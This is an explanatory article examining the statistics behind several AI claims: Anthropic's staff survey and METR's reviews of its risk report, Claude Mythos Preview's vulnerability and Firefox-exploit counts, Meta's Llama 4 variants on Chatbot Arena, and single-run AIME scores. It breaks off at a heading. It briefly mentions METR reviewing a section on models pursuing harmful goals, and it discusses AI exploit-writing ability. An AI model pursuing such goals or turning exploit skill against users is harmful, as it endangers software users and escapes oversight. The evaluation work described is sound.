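Anthropic repeated the survey with 18 people for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model whose system card appeared in April 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic published these numbers without asking anyone to clarify their answers, though it suspected that following up would have lowered them, as it had for Opus 4.6. METR had sent Anthropic its list of objections on March 25, but Anthropic did not explain why it had dropped the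 follow-up.

The original answers barely differed between the two surveys, at five out of 16 (31%) and five out of 18 (28%), although the headline results rose from none out of 16 to five out of 18. With groups this small, the difference between the original answers has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the surveys could easily have missed a real rise of 20 points. Mythos Preview was much better at some research tasks. On the code-speedup task, it reached a factor of 399 with standard scaffolding, against 190 for Opus 4.6. Staff may have thought that neither model was close to doing the whole job, or the survey may have been too crude to detect the improvement.

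Anthropic wrote that the results were "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a replacement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this was the wrong test, because the same results could also be consistent with the model being a replacement.

By then the survey mattered less. Anthropic had changed its threshold to the ability to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or to accelerate AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. It found that Mythos Preview fell short mainly on the judgement of one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic gave examples of the model's failures to illustrate this judgement, but acknowledged that the basis for it was hard to convey. Although Anthropic had reported the survey more openly than before, its main evidence had become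 harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August updated the threshold again. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed.

METR reviewed two sections of that report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the section on the risk that models might pursue harmful goals. The METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again had a veto and again made no redactions.

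METR then published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in November 2026. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

For this review, Anthropic gave METR much more evidence than a survey, with data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, along with interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main result of the accompanying investigation, which is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had said the February report overlooked this possibility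 of a large speedup without full automation. The result concerns later models, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6.

Hiring records offer another check on claims about entry-level work because they don't depend on forecasts. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. This is consistent with AI taking over some junior tasks. But hiring managers also increasingly wanted autonomy and judgement, and a smaller share of junior positions falls far short of showing that a model can do an entire junior job.

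Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Outsiders can see where the gaps are, but they cannot redo the analysis as they can with the 16 survey answers.

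## Claude Mythos Preview and the claim of thousands of vulnerabilities

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its skill at hacking. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their own software first. Anthropic claimed the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave human review results for only 198 reports.

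The technical post is more careful than the headlines that followed. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had identified "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities", meaning the top two of four severity levels, but could not be certain of those ratings. Security contractors had reviewed 198 reports, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and coming within one level in 98%. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues extrapolated from this subset that if "these results hold consistently for our remaining findings", Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

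### Why 198 reports could have been enough

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected in its headline that the claims "rely on just 198 manual reviews". But 198 is an adequate sample if it is random. An agreement rate of 89% means agreement on 176 or 177 reports, and for 176 the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 93%. Even 84% would support a claim of thousands, provided the model had rated several thousand findings as severe.

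Precision depends almost entirely on how many reports reviewers check, unless they check a large part of the whole pool. It therefore matters little that the 198 reports were a small fraction of the findings. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points if they came from a pool of 20,000 and 2.1 if the pool was 2,000.

The main weakness of the 89% figure is that Anthropic selected the reports behind it rather than drawing them at random. Its researchers gave the model a program's source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. They then asked another copy of the model whether each resulting report was "real and interesting", which removed minor problems, and sent the most severe remaining bugs to the contractors. The 89% therefore applies to reports that passed the model's own filter and ranked near the top for severity, and it may not hold for the rest.

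Most of the bugs described in the post were memory errors, which a tool called AddressSanitizer can confirm automatically when the program crashes. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparable check for logic bugs, where the program runs normally but does something it should not, such as letting a user log in without a password.

The researchers also do not explain in the post how they counted false alarms, meaning reports that did not describe a real vulnerability, when they measured agreement. If 98% of ratings were within one level, only three or four of the 198 were further apart, which leaves little room for false alarms. In a larger review published in May, about 9% of the findings that the model had rated severe were not valid, which would be about 19 out of 198. Either Anthropic left false alarms out of the April calculation or the first reports were much more reliable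 than the later ones, and in both cases the 89% is a poor guide to the remaining findings.

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, focused on these unreported false alarms. They wrote that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel", and that nobody could tell whether the examples were representative without the error rate of the model's unfiltered output. They cited research on similar models in which an AI that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible-sounding flaws in already correct code.

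Anthropic disclosed some of the selection. The 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, one of its main examples, was the most critical result from about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the researchers warned that this number makes sense only in hindsight. They also reported no false positives in the video software FFmpeg, where AddressSanitizer confirmed every crash, but gave no false-positive rate for the whole search. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, pointed out that the model's 244-page system card included neither such a rate nor a count of vulnerabilities.

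Some of the secrecy was justified because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes, which are short codes calculated from a document. When it later releases a report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the document existed in April, so the company cannot substitute a better one. But as the researchers noted, a hash proves nothing about the document's contents, and it gives no information about the reports that Anthropic discarded.

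### The reviews of May and November

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a direct test of the April extrapolation. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 findings, 6,202 of which it rated as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be valid (90.6%) but confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%).

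The condition Anthropic set in April did not hold. A finding rated high or critical stays in the severe group when a reviewer agrees exactly with the rating, so at the April agreement rate, reviewers would have confirmed about 89% of the 1,752 as severe, or at least 84% after allowing for chance. The actual figure was more than 20 percentage points lower.

The claim of "thousands" still held at the lower rate because there were so many findings. Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by 62.4% and projected nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities, where a rate of 89% would have given about 5,500. The projection assumes that the 4,450 findings still awaiting review are as likely to be severe as those already reviewed. But with 1,094 confirmed, only 906 more, or about one in five of the remaining findings, would need to be severe for the total to reach 2,000.

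Anthropic also announced in May that it and its partners had together found more than ten thousand severe vulnerabilities. That total is harder to check. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity, but Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' findings overall had been independently reviewed.

Anthropic's public dashboard showed that by 22 May outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings of all severities and confirmed 1,726 of them (90.8%) as valid. This rate mostly reflects findings the model considered severe, which made up about nine in ten of those reviewed but only 27% of the whole pool. The firms had reviewed only about 150 of the 16,817 findings the model had rated medium or low.

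By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The standard error of that percentage is only 0.3 points if the findings are independent. But the pool had grown to 37,966 candidates, and the firms had not reviewed the other 31,590, although maintainers had responded to reports on some of them. The valid share of the whole pool would be 16% if none of the 31,590 were valid and 99% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but using the 6,376 reviews to narrow that range requires an assumption about the unreviewed candidates.

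With a much smaller random sample of 200 of those remaining candidates, the firms could estimate the valid share to within about 7 percentage points either way. Anthropic instead gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, which makes sense for a programme that aims to fix the most dangerous flaws first but makes the results less useful for estimating how many of the other candidates are real. The November figures also include findings from other Claude models, so 94.2% is not a score for Mythos Preview alone.

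### Valid, severe and patched

The dashboard tracks findings from discovery to repair. The maintainers, who look after the open-source software, receive the reports and decide what to fix.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
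| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

These numbers do not form a funnel in which each group is part of the one before. In November, 63% of the reports to maintainers had skipped outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the raw findings. The 629 patches could have come from reviewed or unreviewed reports. They amount to 12.4% of all reports and 1.7% of all candidates, but neither percentage is the share of findings that were real. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, noted that Anthropic uses "disclosed" for findings it has reported privately to maintainers, not for those it has made public.

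Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any triage. A valid finding is one that an outside firm has confirmed is real. Valid findings include bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is not normally reachable. Anthropic describes the valid share as only one proxy for impact, and says the number of patches is more reliable but slower to appear.

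Reports on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, show how much the definition matters. In November 2026 Anthropic's automated scanning service sent curl's maintainers 45 suspected vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one completely wrong. The success rate is therefore 91% if all real problems count, but 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Stenberg called the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities", and said curl had recently become stricter about what qualifies. The result does not show that 11% would be typical elsewhere, since Stenberg did not know which model the service used and many AI tools had already examined curl's code.

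Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings in the ledger where Anthropic lists its hashes and the status of each report. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually give a rating when they publish a security advisory, so this comparison leaves out flaws that they fixed quietly or had not yet fixed. But in the May review, the outside firms also lowered many of the model's ratings.

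Garrity also doubted that more than 90% of findings were valid, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weak evidence, since Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, but also if the bug was already known or if an edit to the report produces a new hash. Known bugs still count as valid under Anthropic's definition.

The records did differ in other ways. In June, Garrity found 27 fixes in the ledger, while the dashboard listed 88 published advisories. In a later comparison, the dashboard listed 421 patched findings and the ledger had 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by then, which may explain part of the gap. In November, Anthropic lowered three of the dashboard's totals, including the number of reports to maintainers, after finding that many reports were duplicates.

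The low number of patches attracted the most suspicion. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch and that there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic had given three explanations in May: most reports were still within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing details, it was probably missing fixes maintainers had made without an announcement, and the maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

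By November the 90-day period could explain only part of the gap between reports and patches. Many of the 5,087 reports were less than 90 days old, but Anthropic had already counted 1,596 by 22 May, more than five months earlier. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60% of the early reports would still have been unpatched, although some may since have turned out to be duplicates. The rest could be real flaws that maintainers had no time to fix, minor bugs that they did not consider worth fixing, or false alarms. The patch count alone does not show how many reports fall into each group, so it can neither confirm nor refute the claim of thousands of severe vulnerabilities.

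### The 181 Firefox exploits

An attacker needs both a vulnerability and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. In the April post, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

The figure of 181 counts successful trials, which used vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found. Schneier on Security incorrectly described it as 181 usable attacks built from vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. According to the system card, Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crashes from Firefox 147 and ran five trials for each, or 250 in total. The prompt assigned a starting category, but the model could look through all the crashes and choose another. It worked on the browser's JavaScript engine without the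 sandbox, a barrier that normally contains an attack. A trial earned full marks if the model could run its own code and half marks if it gained partial control.

The 181 full successes are 72.4% of the 250 trials. But Anthropic reported in the card that "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs", whichever category the model had started from, so it repeated the test without the crashes from those bugs. According to *Firefox 147*, an independent summary that transcribes the card's charts, full successes fell to 4.4%, while the share of trials with at least partial control was 85.2%, compared with 84.0% before. The second test probably also had 250 trials, since every percentage reported for it is a multiple of 0.4, so 4.4% would be 11 trials.

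This is an extreme case of clustering. The 250 trials are good evidence of how reliably the model can exploit this set of crashes, with a 95% Wilson interval of 67% to 78%. They provide very little evidence about what share of browser flaws it can exploit, because nearly all the successes depended on two flaws. The number of distinct bugs exploited is more informative about that share. Mythos Preview exploited four across the two versions of the test, and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

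flyingpenguin went too far in concluding that, without the two bugs, Mythos Preview was indistinguishable from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet produced a full exploit in two trials and Mythos Preview in 11. If the models were equally capable and the trials independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. This is modest evidence of a difference, because the 11 successes also came from very few bugs. The models differed much more in partial control, which Mythos Preview achieved in 85.2% of trials and Sonnet in 12.0%.

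Anthropic deserves credit for running the second test and publishing the result, but the April post that popularised the figure of 181 exploits did not mention the two bugs alongside it. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.4% on the same test, against 70.8% for Mythos Preview, but did not give scores without the two bugs in that part of the card. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the newer model can exploit more flaws or only exploits the same two more reliably.

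Two academic benchmarks avoid this problem by testing many flaws separately. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in May. ExploitBench uses 41 past vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of them at least once in six attempts. No other model tested with the same surrounding software did so on any of them. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities from a wider range of software. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them, each within two hours, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

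ExploitGym counts a success only if the model exploited the vulnerability it was given. Mythos Preview would have scored 226 without that rule, because it exploited a different flaw in 69 cases. The Firefox test had no such rule, so two bugs could account for successes that began from many different crashes.

### How much of the increase came from the model

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development and none is the Firefox test, so the evidence for a large advance in writing exploits does not depend on the 181 trials.

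Epoch AI was less sure about finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded high and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and people who spend far more on searching will find more flaws even with an older model. The security startup AISLE also claimed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used as examples. Recognising a flaw in selected code may be much easier than finding it in an entire program, so this doesn't show that those models could have made the same discoveries.

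An earlier scan of curl was a harder test, because its maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities. According to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, the maintainers confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. Five findings in one unusually well-checked program are a very small sample, but they are consistent with earlier models having found most of what Mythos Preview could find there.

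Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models in finding vulnerabilities was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. The May review and Garrity's comparison show that it still overrated severity, but neither includes equivalent figures for older models. A fairer comparison would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, and have reviewers assess the reports without knowing which model produced them.

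## Llama 4 and the 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a request, read answers from two unnamed AI models, and vote for the better one or for a tie. The site turns the votes into ratings and a ranking that is influential in the press and the AI industry. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model in second place. But Meta had earned that rating with a different version from the one it released, and researchers soon reported that the company had tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch.

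### From votes to ratings

A simple share of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Chatbot Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method that is also common in sports rankings. It assumes that the gap between two ratings, R_A and R_B, determines how often model A beats model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The site's software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. Under the formula, a model with a 10-point lead over another is expected to beat it 51.4% of the time, and a model with a 100-point lead 64% of the time. Two models can be compared without facing each other directly, because the software uses their results against shared opponents.

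Each vote is partly a matter of chance, so every rating has a standard error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) derives a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes for a model that faces equally strong opponents. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

### The version in second place

Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduced, attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick but did not explain how it differed from the released version. After users raised questions, the site's operators, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of its match-ups. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It dropped from second to fifth place when LMArena adjusted the ratings for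 length and formatting.

LMArena then added the released version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal, and that older systems such as Qwen 2.5 ranked above widely used Claude models. That rank is therefore a poor guide to Maverick's general ability. On the capability index in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, the model ranked 15th of 101 at its release.

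Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that the one on LMArena was optimised for chat (report archived by the AI Incident Database). The Verge found no explicit breach of LMArena's rules. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, rejected a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

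Later that month, when the released version of Maverick was 35th, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more direct in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*). He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. This is strong evidence that most of the drop came from Meta submitting a different model, not from luck in the votes.

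### Counting the private variants

Singh and colleagues found the 27 variants by asking anonymous models on Chatbot Arena to name themselves and their makers. They collected 5,864 match-ups between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor of Meta that had its own models on the site, and they disclose this in the paper.

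Seven of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on only 18 replies in total, and two of those seven on one reply each. All seven models have names beginning "unicorn-engine". A model's reply about its origins can also be wrong. LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT or a Google model, and a model that another company had built on Llama might well identify itself as Llama. But LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply. If the seven doubtful models belonged to someone else, Meta would still have tested 20, and the gain calculated below would be almost the same.

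### The gain from choosing the highest of N scores

Suppose a company tests N equally good variants and publishes only the highest rating. Let F(x) be the probability that one variant's rating falls below x. The highest of N independent ratings falls below x only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)^N. The expected maximum then exceeds the average by

∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

This is always positive if N is at least 2 and chance plays any part, because a fraction between 0 and 1 gets smaller when raised to a power greater than 1.

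| Variants tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Points at 3,000 votes each | Points at 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. A company that tests 27 equally good models with 3,000 votes each and publishes only the highest rating can expect that rating to be 13 points too high, which would make an evenly matched model appear to win 51.8% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to choosing the best of several training runs.

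The two sides of the dispute nearly agree on the gain from testing identical variants. For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, Singh and colleagues put it at 17.7 points, using a formula that is accurate only when the number of variants is very large and otherwise overstates the gain. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at about 11 points, and the exact calculation gives 14.

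The larger disagreement is about variants that differ in quality, as real ones do. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 such variants raised the best rating by about 50 points. Since the expected gain for 20 variants is 1.87 standard deviations, the simulated ratings must have had a standard deviation of about 27 points. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of 100 points for only 10 variants, which would require a standard deviation of 65. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier version of the simulation. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the earlier result depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. The objection also applies to the 50-point gain, because nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta's variants differed.

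Another objection in the note was that the simulation mixed up choosing a better model with choosing a lucky one. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the votes add an error of 6.3 points. The best of 27 would then exceed the average by about 42 points, of which 38 would reflect a real difference and 4 would be luck. Luck adds less than the 13 points it would add if the variants were identical, because real differences mostly decide which variant comes first.

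LMArena considers the real part of the gain a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But a higher true rating on Chatbot Arena means only that the site's visitors prefer the model's answers, possibly for their length or formatting. More votes would not remove that advantage. Private testing is also unfair to companies that don't use it. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's maker could choose from several variants, while the competitor submitted only one.

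### Two submissions of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They then compared two slightly different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

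LMArena replied that the identical copies had performed as expected. It gave their scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with a margin of 18 to 22 points, so the difference was within the noise. It also complained that the researchers had left out these intervals even though LMArena had supplied them. The omission was serious because the paper is about misleading scores. The current version includes intervals, with margins of 19 to 23 points for the two copies.

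LMArena is right that the gap is unremarkable. If the printed margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points for each score and about 15 for the difference, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this does not answer the criticism, because best-of-N selection uses that noise to raise the reported score. A company that always kept the higher of two such scores would gain 6 points on average.

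Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two versions of the larger model. Their intervals, with margins of up to 29 points, also overlap, but intervals can overlap even when chance would rarely produce the gap, because the standard error of the difference between two equally precise scores is only 1.4 times that of each score. Here the standard error of the difference is about 17 points, and equally good models would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "the extreme ends" of those they obtained. If they chose them from more than two results, such a gap would be less surprising.

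These tests also show roughly how far luck can move a model in the ranking. That part of the leaderboard had about one model for every four points, so a lucky 13 points would move a model up three or four places, compared with the 30 places between Maverick's two versions.

### Who could test, and what they learned

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more models. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

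This weakens the charge of favouritism, but the rules were less clear than LMArena suggested. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which implies that the existing policy did not. A version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* includes such a sentence. It also lets developers withdraw an unreleased model before its rating has stabilised. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, though the laboratories may not have known about the option or may have had nothing to test.

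Private variants also give developers more data, because developers can see the prompts that visitors send to their models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. This data can help with future tests, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

To estimate the benefit of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Chatbot Arena. When trained without Arena data, the model beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9% of the time, a relative gain of 112%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

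LMArena objected that the experiment could not show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena because another AI model had judged these answers. The objection is sound, but the experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data can improve a model's results on similar prompts without improving the model in general. A gain of 26 percentage points on 500 prompts is far too large to be noise.

LMArena's strongest defence was that it published a score only for the model a company released. This rule should stop a company from advertising the score of an unreleased variant, although it failed to do so with Llama 4. A company can still test many variants and release the one with the highest score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that LMArena had not addressed this point. He wanted each top model to have a footnote with the number of variants its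 developer had tested and the scores of those it had not released. Meta has not published the scores of its other variants, so outsiders cannot calculate how much it gained from choosing among them.

### Later changes to the rules

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena adopted neither proposal. Instead, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes.

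The company's earlier choice cannot bias new votes. If the site calculated the rating from new votes alone, the part of the gain due to luck would disappear. If it combined 2,000 new votes with 3,000 old ones, an initial bias of 13 points would shrink to about 8.

The site, now called Arena, has since extended the rule to any model first tested anonymously, however many variants the company tried. Under its policy of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), such a model's score is preliminary until the model receives enough new votes. The policy does not include the number of votes required. To address the Llama 4 problem, Arena also requires a company that wants a score published shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if that turns out to be false.

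A more recent version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and still lets companies test several variants and receive the results privately. The rules give readers more confidence that a listed score belongs to the released model. But this version doesn't require companies to disclose how many variants they tested, so readers still can't tell whether a score was the best of two or the best of 27.

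### A launch table with only wins

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he was leaving Meta to launch a startup. He did not name the affected benchmarks in the quoted remarks, and only the Chatbot Arena case is documented. His account does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, which was about training on test questions.

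Using different models for different benchmarks inflates scores more than choosing one model for all of them. Suppose a company has 27 equally good variants and seven benchmarks with independent errors of the same size. If it picks the variant with the best average, each score will be about 0.76 standard errors too high on average. If it picks the best variant for each benchmark separately, each score will be 2 standard errors too high on average, and no single model will have produced all the scores in the table.

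According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta's launch table for Llama 4 showed Maverick outperforming both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash across seven benchmarks, with up to 14 wins and no losses.

In 2007, John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos proposed a test for such runs of success in medical research. The test estimates how likely each study was to succeed, given its size and the strength of the effect, and compares the expected number of successes with the number reported. If too many successes were reported, some failures may be missing from the record.

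Suppose a model is truly 3 points better than its rival on a test of 198 questions, and both score around 85% in a single run. If their errors are independent, the better model will score higher about 80% of the time. The chance that a launch table with 12 such comparisons shows 12 wins is 0.8^12, or 7%. For 14 wins out of 14, it is 4%. A reader who thought the true leads were about that size would have reason to ask whether the developer had left out some losses.

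The answer depends heavily on the assumed chance of winning. A model with a 95% chance of winning each comparison would win all 14 about half the time, so a table with only wins may simply describe a much better model.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they rarely are. Maverick's score on each benchmark counts in two comparisons, so one lucky result can produce two wins. Benchmarks also test overlapping skills, so a reader who doesn't know the true leads should expect a model that is ahead on one science test to be ahead on another. If each win has an 80% chance and the margins in 12 comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, the model will win all 12 about 35% of the time instead of 7%. With perfect correlation, the figure rises to 80%. The test is therefore too weak to show that results are missing from a table of related benchmarks.

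The number of comparisons a developer ran is more informative than the number of wins in its table. A model that is only as good as its rivals has a 58% chance of winning at least 12 of 24 independent comparisons, and its developer could fill a table with those 12 without misreporting any number. The LessWrong post *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* made a similar point about Meta's table, calling Meta's choices "a little suspicious" and noting that the testing company Artificial Analysis had confirmed the scores, but only on the benchmarks Meta had chosen.

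Maverick did less well in other comparisons. Artificial Analysis initially gave it 49 points on its overall index, against 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though it may have tested a different version of GPT-4o from the one in Meta's table. It later raised Maverick to 50 after accepting a wider range of answer formats. In a test of understanding long stories by the website Fiction.live, Maverick scored 28.1% at the greatest length, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Meta's announcement had described Maverick's results as only "comparable" to DeepSeek's on reasoning and coding. To judge whether the seven benchmarks in Meta's table were representative, readers would need to know all the benchmarks and competing models Meta had tried.

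## Thirty-question mathematics tests and single runs

A developer can publish a lucky score even without choosing among variants, because a model can score differently each time it is run on the same test. The effect is largest on short tests. AIME, a mathematics contest for high school students, is one of the most widely used. Its two papers each year have 30 questions in total, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

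Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, reported that Open-RS3, a small model they had trained for about $42, scored 46.7% on the 2024 questions, "surpassing o1-preview", an OpenAI model listed at 44.6%. Open-RS3 had answered 14 of the 30 questions correctly, and its lead over o1-preview was less than one question. Dang and Ngo made it by training a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for good answers. Two other models they trained in similar ways each scored 30.0%, or nine correct answers. When other researchers later ran Open-RS3 ten times, it averaged 29.7%.

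### A lead of two questions

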